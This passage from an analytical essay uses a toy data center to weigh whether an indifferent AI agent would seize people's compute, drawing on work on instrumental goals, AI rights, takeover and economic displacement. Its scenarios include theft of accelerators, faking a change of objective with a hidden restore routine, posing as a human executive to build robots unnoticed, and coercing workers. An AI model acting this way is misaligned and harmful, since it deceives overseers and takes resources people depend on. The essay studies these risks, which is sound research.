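Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, so that a paperclip AI could not make people worse off.

The argument is clever, but its assumptions fit the facility badly, and it fails if the agent can carry out the break-in itself. Gans acknowledges that an AI that keeps its original goal while it learns would have no control problem, so Proposition 2 would apply again. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible. In a data center, though, the agent might not need to learn much. It could write a program that guesses passwords, and that program would have no goals to conflict with the agent's.

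The agent could also start a copy of itself. If its objective counts proofs no matter which copy finds them, both copies have the same interests, so neither has a reason to take the other's compute.

Gans considers whether the first AI could give its helper the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He argues that the helper could never be certain it had finished, and being switched off is irreversible, so it would keep itself running and go on accumulating power. People have trouble giving an AI their goals because they can't write down everything they value, but if somebody wrote the proof-searcher's objective in a line or two, the proof-searcher can give its helper the same text. Gans's argument is stronger for an agent whose objective came out of training, since that agent may be unable to state what it values.

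Even a helper with different goals may be worth the risk. Suppose that in the uncertain search, the helper either hands over all 900 accelerators or takes everything and leaves the agent with no chance. The stakes are the same as in the earlier gamble for all 1,000, so the agent should switch the helper on if the chance of a handover is above about 40%. Gans's proof assumes that this chance is zero and that the AI understands all the consequences of improving itself. A less capable agent could make the mistake that Gans worries people will make.

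### Renting as an alternative to theft

Suppose that Gans is right and the agent has to trade, or that the agent compares the two options. Let k be 900, and suppose the agent can rent any accelerator for 60% of its output. The agent can cover the rent by using each accelerator for paid work 60% of the time and for its own search the other 40%.

Stealing an accelerator costs the agent less than renting one when the user who holds it has a strength below 0.3. At 0.3, stealing one more costs 60% of an accelerator, the same as renting. The agent therefore does best if it steals the 270 accelerators held by users weaker than that and rents the other 630.

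| Plan | Seized | Rented | Net gain | Net gain if any theft costs the agent 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize only | 450 | 0 | 225 | 125 |
| Rent only | 0 | 900 | 360 | 360 |
| Seize 270 and rent 630 | 270 | 630 | 441 | 341 |

Without a rental market, a penalty of 100 accelerators doesn't stop the agent from stealing, because it would still gain 125. With a rental market, the same penalty is enough, because stealing saves the agent only 81 accelerators compared with renting everything. An agent that can buy compute is therefore easier to deter from stealing it.

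But the users lose 450 accelerators if the agent can only steal, and all 900 if it can rent. This outbidding leaves the hospital worse off, contrary to Gans's conclusion about voluntary trade. These figures assume that the rent stays at 60% however much the agent rents. In a real market the rent would rise, and who could still pay would depend on people's incomes as well as the agent's budget.

### Contracts with an AI

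Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that trade could also prevent a much larger conflict. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They have in mind AIs that can pursue long-term plans, have goals at odds with people's, and are strong enough to stand some chance in a conflict.

Under current law such an AI is its owner's property. If it uses computing time for its own goal, its owner has a reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a simple game in which "attack" means trying to permanently disempower the other side and "ignore" means not trying to.

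| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The threat of punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to switch it off.

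A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest many small contracts instead, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In one illustrative example, each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, so 1,667 deals are worth more than the attack. In another, an attack is worth 10 and a deal 4, so three deals are enough.

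Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would, in general, just mean more deals. That is too optimistic. If the agent multiplies value by γ for each round of delay, even endless trade is worth only

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. The agent's annual discount factor therefore has to be above about 0.80 with one deal a day, or about 0.99 with one deal a month. For a less patient agent, no number of deals is enough.

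They also assume that trade has no fixed end. A proof-searcher that needs nothing after its 100-day search could make at most 100 daily deals, worth 300 in the first version of the game. Near the end, it would have little future trade to lose by stealing.

Even when lasting trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If V is what the agent expects from lasting trade, their payoffs imply that it should cooperate only if its confidence that people will too is above

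1,000/(V − 4,000)

The agent has to be at least 50% sure that people will cooperate if trade is worth 6,000, and about 17% sure if it is worth 10,000. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, the agent has to be almost certain. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

Human history also gives some support to the idea that trade discourages conflict. Indian cities with a long tradition of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in one review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. But people who trade may also come to like each other, which would give them a reason for restraint that an indifferent agent lacks.

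### When trade stops protecting people

Hall and Waser expected capable systems to cooperate because cooperation would benefit them, but in the 2016 resource model an agent cooperates only while it gets more from trade than from force. Salib and Goldstein accept this condition and try to show that it would hold for a long time.

One reason is that fighting wastes resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Similarly, in the jungle example with k = 400, the agent would keep 500 of the 900 accelerators it seized, so both sides would be better off if people handed over 600.

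A peaceful bargain can therefore be very bad for people. They would give up 600 accelerators just to avoid losing the other 300. The agent's strength determines the terms, and people do better if they can make seizure less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. Suppose the operator could remotely disable half of any accelerators the agent stole. At k = 900, the agent's net gain from theft would fall from 225 to about 56. A penalty of 100 would then be enough to deter theft even without a rental market.

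The other reason is that people may still have something to sell. If they have only resources, trade protects them only until they have sold those resources. After that, their protection depends on their labor. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could benefit from human labor even if it did every job better. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which never has enough computing time. Controlling repair robots would leave it less computing time for finding primes, so it may do better to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with something that takes less computing time to produce.

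This is an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose an agent needs 10 accelerator-hours to control a robot through a repair, but only two to earn a technician's fee. Hiring the technician then saves it eight accelerator-hours. If the robot later needs only one accelerator-hour for the repair, hiring the technician saves compute only if the fee falls below half its old level, which may be too low for people to live on.

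The argument also fails if people use up the resource that the AI most lacks. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that is short of energy, which would rather do the repairs itself than feed the workers, and has reason to take over the world's power supply. They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of computing capacity, because people don't need chips to survive.

That is true of the technician but not of the hospital, which needs accelerators to analyze scans. Trade may prevent a war and still leave people without compute, because comparative advantage gives the agent a reason both to keep useful workers alive and to buy every accelerator they might otherwise have used.

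Salib and Goldstein also accept that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could defeat people while losing and risking almost nothing, or if it had no limits on its own time and resources. They think AIs that people can reliably switch off, such as a proof-searcher confined to 100 accelerators, pose no serious threat with or without rights. Their proposal covers the wide range of AIs between these extremes. Owning property would give these AIs something to lose, so people could fine them for theft. People could also make the AIs' rights conditional on not using their wealth to become more dangerous.

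### Changing the objective to gain trust

An agent may lose a lot because nobody believes its promises. Suppose the operator has 300 idle accelerators and is willing to lend them to the proof-searcher, but lending them would give it access to the controls of the whole facility. The agent promises to leave the other 600 alone. In the uncertain search, 400 accelerators give it an 86.5% chance of a proof and all 1,000 give it 99.3%, so it would gain by breaking the promise once it had access. The operator foresees this and refuses, and the agent's chance stays at 39.3%.

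Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own utility function to include a large penalty for using accelerators that nobody assigned to it, and the operator can inspect the result. The promise becomes credible because the rewritten agent would lose by breaking it. The operator agrees to the loan. The change raises the chance of a proof from 39.3% to 86.5%, so the agent has good reason to make it under its original objective.

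Omohundro argued that agents protect their utility functions, but he allowed for cases in which an agent gains by changing its own. In his example, an agent deters attackers by adding a term for revenge, which works only if the attackers believe the term is there. An indifferent agent can have a similar reason to give weight to other people's interests. If it gives weight only to the operator's interests, the hospital may still fear it and demand a shutdown, so the agent could gain by giving weight to the hospital's interests too.

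The proof-searcher would gain even more by only pretending to change its objective. If it fooled the operator, it could take everything and have a 99.3% chance of a proof. If the operator would switch it off on discovering the deception, a real change is better for the agent only when the chance of being caught pretending is above about 13%. The agent might also really change but first hide a routine that later restores the old objective. Checking the code once is not enough if the agent can change it again, and a trained agent may have no line of code specifying its values.

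An agent can also use this technique against people. In a negotiation over 900 accelerators, it could give itself a huge penalty for accepting fewer than 720. If people believe the penalty is real, their best option may be to give in. The agent could make its threats credible in the same way.

So the technique can protect people from an agent that needs their cooperation and can't easily deceive them. An agent that has nothing to fear from anybody gains nothing by becoming trustworthy, so it matters whether the agent becomes trustworthy before it reaches that point, and whether it stays trustworthy afterward.

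### Why an indifferent agent might not just leave us alone

Nate Soares, who co-developed the 2016 resource model, responds in *But why would the AI kill us?* to the many people who expect a powerful AI to ignore humanity because it has better things to do. His post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

An AI can take what is nearby as well as the far greater energy and matter elsewhere in the universe. Soares repeats this point from the 2016 paper in reply to the usual mistake, which Tipler made, of arguing that an AI would leave people's resources alone because there is so much more elsewhere. Soares adds that an AI might kill everybody without using their bodies, for instance by enclosing the sun to collect its energy and leaving the Earth to freeze.

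It is also a mistake to assume that free compute nearby would remove an agent's reason to seize the compute people use. Suppose 10,000 idle accelerators next door are free for anybody to use, and the proof-searcher gets one point per accelerator. It takes all 10,000, and at k = 400 it still gains another 500 points (900 − 400) by seizing the 900 accelerators that people use.

More compute elsewhere does protect people if it makes taking theirs less worthwhile for the agent. In the uncertain search, 10,000 extra accelerators would reduce the chance of failure to less than one in a billion trillion. The hospital's accelerators could then add practically nothing, and even a tiny risk of retaliation would be a reason to leave them alone. Anyone who argues that abundant compute would protect people therefore has to show that the agent has nearly enough, or that taking the nearby resources would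 mean giving up something better.

Soares has two further reasons to doubt that the AI would leave people alone. The first is that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first, and killing people may be easier than monitoring them forever. The second is that although the AI could trade with people, it would stop once it could turn the matter they are made of into a better trading partner. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. Horses survive largely because some people like them, but an indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people.

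### How small a share people would need

In the comments, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that the post leaves out how much the AI would gain. He guesses that killing everybody would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month, which is also a very small loss compared with all that it could eventually reach.

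If the gain is that small, almost any reason to spare people outweighs it. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies spend far more on preserving nature or respecting other people's gods. He thinks an AI could easily end up caring that much about the civilization that made it. In response to Soares's point about rivals, another commenter argues that the AI could give every human being several superintelligent guards, which wouldn't use much energy even compared with what people need to live.

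Soares replies that he was only writing about an AI that is completely indifferent. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it safe in every other way. He and Christiano can both be right. An agent that values every extra bit of compute equally would take one part in a trillion if doing so had no downside, but an agent with even slight care for people might not, just as slight care saved one user in the uncertain search. Christiano's figures also weaken the case that an indifferent agent would take the compute, since a gain of one part in a trillion disappears if taking it uses up or risks a comparable amount.

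Christiano still thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but for other reasons. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely one. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to an AI without rivals, but it could decide which of two rivals wins. An agent in such a conflict might take people's resources even if it would have spared them in peacetime.

His estimate of the share applies to an AI that can expand across the universe. In the facility, people use 90% of the accelerators. Those 900 would be a billionth of the agent's compute only if it had 900 billion accelerators, so it would have to expand enormously without them before their share was small enough to protect anybody. Until then, the hospital has to rely on the cost of taking its accelerators, or on the agent having a better way to get accelerators.

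## Checking whether the agent depends on the people it would displace

People currently replace broken accelerators, so an agent that takes too much from people could ruin the firms that keep its hardware running.

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-center reliability at Google, raised this dependence as an objection to the 2016 resource model. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), he accepts that the model's results follow from its assumptions but doubts three of them: that the agent knows everything, that it stands outside the world, and that its resources last forever. A real agent builds its picture of the world from sensor data, and that picture can be wrong. The agent itself consists of processors, memory chips, cables and cooling pumps, which fail at random.

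Correcting only one of these assumptions changes little. An agent that can't break but lacks knowledge has time to learn, and the model can already treat knowledge as a resource. An agent made of parts that never wear out only has to avoid dismantling itself. If parts wear out but the agent knows everything and isn't made of them, the decay only slows its growth.

With all three corrections, the agent runs on parts that will fail, needs people to replace them, and doesn't know exactly which people. To replace one processor, it may need the technicians in the building, a manufacturer abroad and the trade routes in between. Neyer concludes that such an agent may be "extremely gentle" because it doesn't want to kill itself by accident.

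### Adding upkeep to the example

Suppose that 10% of the facility's accelerators fail each year, and that people need 300 of their 900 to run the firms that replace them. The proof-searcher gets one point per year for each accelerator it has. If it takes all 1,000, the firms close for good, and it has 1,000 accelerators in the first year, 900 in the second and 810 in the third. If it leaves the firms their 300, it has 700 every year. After T years, its total score is

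taking all 1,000: 10,000 × (1 − 0.9^T)

leaving 300: 700 × T

| Years | Total from taking all 1,000 | Total from leaving 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 4 | 3,439 | 2,800 |
| 8 | 5,695 | 5,600 |
| 9 | 6,126 | 6,300 |
| 20 | 8,784 | 14,000 |

Taking everything gives more in total than leaving 300 for the first eight years, but less from the ninth. With a yearly discount factor of γ and no end date, taking everything is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.9γ) and leaving 300 is worth 700/(1 − γ). Leaving 300 is worth more if γ is above about 0.81. At that discount factor, a point ten years away is worth only 12% of a point today, so the agent doesn't need much patience to spare the firms.

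The agent in this calculation knows exactly which accelerators it needs to leave, so dependence and decay are enough to produce some restraint without any ignorance. But the agent leaves only the 300 accelerators that keep its hardware running, and takes the other 600, including the hospital's.

The firms are also safe only as long as the agent will need them. If it plans to stop after 20 years, it does best to leave the 300 alone for 16 years and take everything for the last four. That gives it 14,639 points, compared with 14,000 if it never takes the 300. Upkeep hardly matters for the search that all 1,000 accelerators would finish in 10 days, because few of them would fail in that time.

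A commenter on Neyer's follow-up post, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, suggests that an AI could survive a decade without maintenance by keeping many of its drives switched off as spares, and adds that chips, the hardest parts to make, fail less often than fans and disks. Rationing hardware this way would help an agent that only needs to stay alive while it builds something better. But if each accelerator lasts for an average of ten years of use, 1,000 of them can provide at most 10,000 accelerator-years, however slowly the agent uses them. The agent gets more than that within 15 years if it leaves the firms alone.

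### Where the agent ends and the world begins

A real agent would first have to find out which accelerators the firms need. Neyer calls this the problem of the "self–other boundary", the line the agent draws between what it needs to keep working and what it can safely use. The agent needs the power plant that supplies the facility, and it seems to need the people who run the plant. It could also need the people who feed those workers or treat them when they are ill.

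Drawing the boundary too narrowly is a more serious mistake than drawing it too widely. An agent that draws it too widely forgoes some resources, makes slower progress and may fall behind a rival, but one that draws it too narrowly may destroy something it needs to survive. Neyer suspects that a complex agent could never compute the boundary exactly, so it would do better to draw it too widely.

He also argues that the problem gets worse as the agent grows, because a larger agent has more to monitor and maintain. For example, if a sensor in a distant probe breaks and the agent doesn't notice, the agent may plan to extract large amounts of gas from an empty hole.

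How much uncertainty would it take to save the hospital? Suppose the hospital uses 300 of the 600 accelerators that the agent would otherwise take, and the agent doesn't know whether the replacement firms would survive without the hospital. With a discount factor of 0.99, its options are worth:

- 40,000 points if it spares the hospital as well as the firms and has 400 accelerators every year.
- 70,000 points if it takes the hospital's accelerators and the firms survive.
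- About 6,400 points if it takes them and the firms collapse.

The agent spares the hospital only if it thinks the chance of a collapse is above 47%. Even a far more patient agent would need a chance of at least 43%, because the hospital's 300 accelerators are 43% of the 700 the agent hopes to have. If a small clinic used only seven accelerators, a chance of about 1% would be enough. So uncertainty about the boundary protects people well only if they hold little that the agent wants.

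The agent may also be able to reduce its uncertainty with a test. It could occupy the hospital's accelerators for one night and see whether anything goes wrong. However, such a test would miss slow damage. If a chip supplier closes, the agent may not notice until spare parts run out.

### An agent that doesn't know what it depends on

Neyer's argument applies only to an agent that knows its map is incomplete. In a comment on Neyer's post, Aaro Salosensaari describes an agent that doesn't know this. It has learned only that it can upload itself to data centers, and has no idea that they are buildings that people supply and repair. Such an agent could copy itself into every available data center and then get stuck, with no free compute left. By then it would also have damaged people's ability to make more compute.

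An agent that doesn't know it depends on people behaves as the 2016 model predicts and takes resources from a region it doesn't value. It resembles the narrow proof-searcher that starts as many copies of its search as the scheduler allows. Its ignorance makes it more dangerous to people, and its eventual failure comes too late to help a hospital that has already lost its accelerators.

Salosensaari also considers an agent that knows about its supply chain but has a poor model of it. If the agent believed it could run a chip plant more efficiently than people do, it might take over the plant, fail and seriously damage the economy. Neyer would expect the agent to be cautious about this, but to be cautious it would need a good estimate of its chance of failing.

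Neyer thinks an agent also takes a risk by copying itself. If it runs in two data centers and the copies disagree, each may conclude that the other has broken. Donald Hobson, who proposed the design for an AI without instrumental goals, answers that three copies could take a majority vote. He also finds it contradictory that Neyer expects the agent to help people whose goals are completely different from its own, yet to avoid the risk of making an exact copy of itself. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, similarly expects an AI to trust its copies far more than it trusts everyone else.

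Salosensaari replies that copies receive different inputs and may diverge, and that one could pretend to cooperate in order to hijack the other's resources. That may be a reason to make only limited copies, but it doesn't answer Hobson's objection, because it isn't a reason to prefer people.

### Gradual automation and forced labor

Ngo accepts that Neyer has a good argument against an AI suddenly killing everybody, but he doesn't think it applies to an AI gradually automating people's work until it no longer needs them. Businesses automate jobs anyway as machines become cheaper. An AI whose goals conflict with people's has another reason to encourage this, because people who do less of the work have less power over the future.

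Hobson describes a quicker way for an AI to stop depending on people. The AI poses as a human chief executive who works remotely, sets up a small robotics company, and has robots build more robots where nobody will notice. The robots can take ten times as long as people on every task, as long as they are reliable. The AI displaces people only once it no longer needs them.

Neyer asks why an AI would replace people, who run on about 90 watts, repair themselves, and can both unplug a cable and debug a neural network. In his experience at Google, getting a robot to reliably reseat an optical cable was "really, really hard". He adds that a global supply chain already exists and that replacing it would put the AI at risk.

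Hobson counters that people take years to train and need protection from radiation and many chemicals, and that the crops that feed them use sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels. By the two men's figures, the sunlight that feeds one technician could instead provide 900 watts of solar power, nearly enough for an accelerator that draws one kilowatt. That is little power if the technician keeps dozens of accelerators running, but it becomes wasteful once a robot can do the same work with less.

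Ngo also points out that many rulers who needed cheap labor enslaved people instead of treating them well. This gap in Neyer's argument matters more than the price of robots, because an agent that needs technicians has a reason to keep them working but not to keep them free. Neyer agrees that this is a risk, but thinks the AI would need a single world government to enslave people, since free countries would otherwise keep attacking its hardware. That might be true if the AI needs workers along every trade route in the world, but it is much less convincing if the AI needs only a few hundred people at a few sites.

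Neyer concedes Ngo's point about gradual automation, and says the AI would then try to keep people alive and working until it could replace them. Hobson has good reason to say the dependence can end, but he is too confident about how soon. He imagines an AI made of superb nanomachines with a 10^−40 chance of breaking down, which assumes that it has already solved the problem Neyer raised. It is more useful to ask, as Ngo suggests, what an AI would have to invent before it was no longer at serious risk of breaking down.

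### What changes when machines do the upkeep

Suppose robots can do everything the replacement firms do, and controlling them takes 100 accelerators. The agent can then take all 1,000 accelerators and have 900 left for its search every year. That is more than 700 in every year, so the agent does better by taking them all, whatever its discount factor. The firms lose their protection if the robots need fewer than 300 accelerators.

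The robots have to come from somewhere. Suppose the agent can build them in five years if it spends 100 of its 700 accelerators on the project each year and leaves the firms alone in the meantime. It is 500 points behind after five years, then gains 200 a year, and is ahead in total by the end of the eighth year. With discounting, the project pays if

γ^5 > 1/3,

which means a discount factor above about 0.80. An agent needs a discount factor above 0.81 to spare the firms in the first place. So in this example, every agent that is patient enough to keep people's firms running is also patient enough to replace them. A slower or more expensive project would need more patience, but the two plans appeal to the same kind of agent, as Ngo's reply implies.

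Neyer's worry about risk still applies when the agent closes the firms. Suppose the robots are ready but might fail, leaving the agent with 1,000 accelerators that nobody can replace. The agent should accept up to a 54% chance of failure if its discount factor is 0.9, but only up to 25% if it is 0.99, because it then has more future output to lose. It could also reduce the risk by testing the robots on a few machines before it closes anything.

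Neyer proposes watching for a sealed data center where machines repair everything and only discarded electronics come in from outside. This would be a clear sign that the agent's dependence on people was ending, but a late one, because the people who do the repairs would already have lost much of their bargaining power by the time the last human task disappeared.

### Spending compute to decide how much to seek

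Unlike the agent in these calculations, a real one has to work out the answers on the accelerators it already has, so it uses compute to decide how much compute to seek. Theorists call an agent "bounded" if it can do only a limited amount of computation, and "embedded" if it is part of the world it acts on.

The 2016 model covers neither kind of agent. For embedded agents, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest building on Orseau and Ring's "space-time embedded intelligence" or on Fallenstein and Taylor's "reflective oracles", a framework for worlds that contain powerful agents reasoning about those worlds. They expect bounded agents to have further goals, including finding out logical truths that are hard to compute.

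The hospital example shows why bounded agents would want such information. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the firms would collapse without the hospital. It then does best by sparing the hospital, which earns it 40,000 points. If it could find out the truth first, it would take the accelerators only when that was safe, and would earn 55,000 points on average. The answer is therefore worth up to 15,000 points, so the uncertainty that protects the hospital also gives the agent a reason to use a lot of compute, and thus accelerators, to study its own supply chain.

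Nobody knows how large such a study would have to be. Salosensaari asks how much compute an agent in one data center would need just to model everything that keeps it running. To decide how long to study, the agent would have to estimate what it was likely to learn. Making that estimate would also take compute, and so would deciding how carefully to make it.

A program has to end this regress with a fixed rule, such as studying for a day and then acting on its best guess. The hospital's fate may depend on that rule, since an agent that leaves things running when in doubt would spare it and one that uses whatever the scheduler offers would not. Two agents with the same objective and hardware could therefore treat the hospital differently, so anyone judging an agent should look at how it handles doubt as well as what it values.

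### Who keeps the hardware running today

Data centers already use AI to find faults, but people still do most repairs. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each, where one failed part can stop the machine. The system prescribes a repair, and a technician carries it out. If several attempts fail, the case goes to expert technicians.

Operators are also reluctant to give AI control of the building. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% would trust a properly trained AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. More than half had difficulty finding qualified staff. Uptime Institute (2025) found that junior facilities employees were in the shortest supply.

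Operators in the 2026 survey replace their servers after about 41 months, or about 29% of them a year. They often replace working servers to get faster ones, so this isn't a failure rate. But an agent that wants to keep up with its rivals' hardware depends on chip makers far more than the 10% in the example implies.

Building data centers takes even more people than running them. Meta's head of data centers told Fortune (2026) that America needs "hundreds of thousands of skilled tradespeople", including electricians, mechanics and fiber technicians. A policy group that Meta formed estimates that data centers could create 697,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones, according to Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026). Meta benefits from high estimates, because communities complain that data centers bring few lasting jobs.

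Meta is also testing robots that could do some of this work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware among their tasks. The robots are still slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors for them, according to tbreak's account of reporting by WIRED. The camera on one inspection robot can't tell a red indicator light from a green one. One worker estimated that robots might take over 80% of the work, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* uses that figure in its headline. Microsoft is developing robots that clean and install optical fiber, which is close to the task that Neyer found so hard to automate. Its stated goal is a data center that maintains itself.

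A data center can run without people for a while. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes an orbital data center where one failure a year disables a tenth of the capacity. Average availability is 99.97% if repairs take one day, and still 97.5% if they take 90. People are most valuable there after rare, large failures from which machines recover slowly. An agent that displaced its technicians might therefore notice little difference for months, and then lose a large part of its hardware at once.

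Chip plants are probably harder to run without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will learn it by trial and error.

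An agent would need much more than a chip plant to be independent of people. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every person had died. To do so, the AIs would have to maintain power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like somebody to work out how automated chip and power production already are.

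Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He points to robots' clumsy hands and high repair costs, and expects that automating 95% to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest will long be cheaper than automating all of it. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so progress in AI could make them useful quickly.

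AI's dependence on people may stop protecting them well before it reaches zero. Lee expects that a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, it could run a society with the help of people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could get by with workers it had coerced or won over.

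## Working out who gets compute when everyone must pay

Even if property rights hold, the agent deceives nobody, and everyone has to pay for accelerators, people could still lose compute because the agent could outbid them.

Suppose the operator rents out all 1,000 accelerators at a single price, initially $2 per accelerator-hour. The agent wants 100, and the hospital, the weather service and the payroll office want 300 each. The hospital would pay up to $5 per accelerator-hour, the weather service up to $3 and the payroll office up to $2.50.

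Then the agent starts doing paid work and spends $2,800 an hour on compute. The price rises to $4, the weather service and the payroll office drop out, and the agent rents 700 accelerators. The hospital keeps its 300, but its bill doubles to $1,200 an hour. If the agent spends $6,000 an hour, the price rises to $6 and the hospital drops out too. A user's bid depends on its money as well as its need, so the hospital can lose its accelerators even if people care far more about the scans than about the proof.

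### How new supply can keep people in the market

Suppose operators can supply any number of extra accelerators at $2 an hour each, counting chips, power, buildings and upkeep. At a price of $4, they profit by building more, and they keep building until the price falls back to $2. The agent's $2,800 then pays for 1,400 accelerators, and all three human users have their 300 again. They lose compute only during construction, but that could take a year, and a hospital can't easily wait that long.

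The agent may also keep getting richer. If each accelerator earns it more than $2 an hour, it can spend the profit on more of them. Once it is the main buyer, the price rises if its spending grows faster than the supply. For example, if its spending doubles every year while the number of accelerators grows by half, the price rises by about a third a year.

Supply can also become more expensive as it grows, because land is limited even when factories can make more chips. Suppose sites and power connections are so scarce that every 500 extra accelerators raise the cost of the next one by $1 an hour. With the agent spending $2,800, the price now settles at $3 and the facility grows to 1,500 accelerators, but the payroll office never gets its share back.

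*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) shows that this difference also determines what happens to workers in an economy where machines do the same work as people. If owners can produce more of every other input, wages may stay the same while the economy grows. If production also needs land or another resource that nobody can produce, that resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the resource's owners receive the gains. Even workers whose wages don't fall can be worse off, because they need land to live on.

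According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), cheaper machine-made goods can raise or lower the price of land, depending on how much buyers spend on those goods in total. Suppose buyers spend $60 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $40 on land, and then the price of the goods halves. If they buy the same amount of goods as before, they spend $30 on them and have $70 left to bid for land, whose price rises by 75%. If they buy three times as many goods, they spend $90 on them and have only $10 left for land, whose price falls to a quarter of what it was.

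*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* also finds that when the stock of compute is fixed, its owners can charge a lasting premium only while users need all its capacity. Chips that sit idle for most of the month don't command a high price, however few there are.

### Korinek's Malthusian race

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that firms invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, instead describes both as supplying services and absorbing resources, which maintain them and let them multiply. These resources include food and housing for people, and electricity and silicon for machines.

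For each group, the labor it supplies changes from one period to the next according to

L′ = G(x) × L

where L is the group's labor, x is what each member absorbs, and G is a growth factor that depends on x. The subsistence level s is the value of x at which G is 1, so that the group neither grows nor shrinks. The machines don't need to be conscious, or to want anything, for this to apply to them.

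In Korinek's simplest example, output depends on land and labor:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the fixed amount of land, A is productivity, and h and m stand for humans and machines. Human and machine work add up, so either can replace the other.

To see what this implies, let T be 1 and α be ½. A person needs one unit of output a year to subsist, and a machine that does the same work needs a quarter of a unit. Without machines, the land supports one million people. With machines, the long-run numbers depend on who receives the income from the land:

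| People's share of land income | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 8.72 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 14.43 | 3.83 |
| 0% | 0 | 16.00 | 4.00 |

If people own all the land, machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, and the land supports a third more people than it did without machines. If machines own some of the land, they use the income to multiply. More workers then share the same land, so the wage falls, and people need land income to make up the difference. If people have no land income, they die out, even though nobody has broken a law and output is at its highest. Korinek uses this case, where only machines remain, to reject the idea that an economy needs people as customers.

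Korinek and Stiglitz call this competition a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the supply of food limits the size of the population. The amount of food and space a person needs hardly changes, while computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years. At first, the machines put little pressure on people, because the machines mostly need scarce materials such as silicon that people have little use for, and people gain from trading with them. Later, the machines drive up the prices of land and energy until people struggle to afford them. People could then decide that they can't afford enough children to replace themselves, even though they might not starve.

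Korinek also proves a general version. If machines keep becoming more productive, both the value of human labor and the number of people tend to zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the income from the scarce resources, so machines never receive more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that people's consumption requires.
- Machines can't do without something that only human labor can produce.

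The second exception looks unlikely to apply to computers, since data centers and solar panels can occupy land that would otherwise grow food. The third, dependence on technicians and chip makers, may not last. That leaves ownership as the most promising protection.

The model leaves out much that could help people, including their ability to vote for taxes. Its long-run outcome may also take a very long time to reach, because each group has to grow or shrink to its final size. But the model does show that indifferent agents can harm people without committing any crime, because the machines in the table are indifferent to whether people exist and the market doesn't correct for that.

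### What an hour of human work is worth

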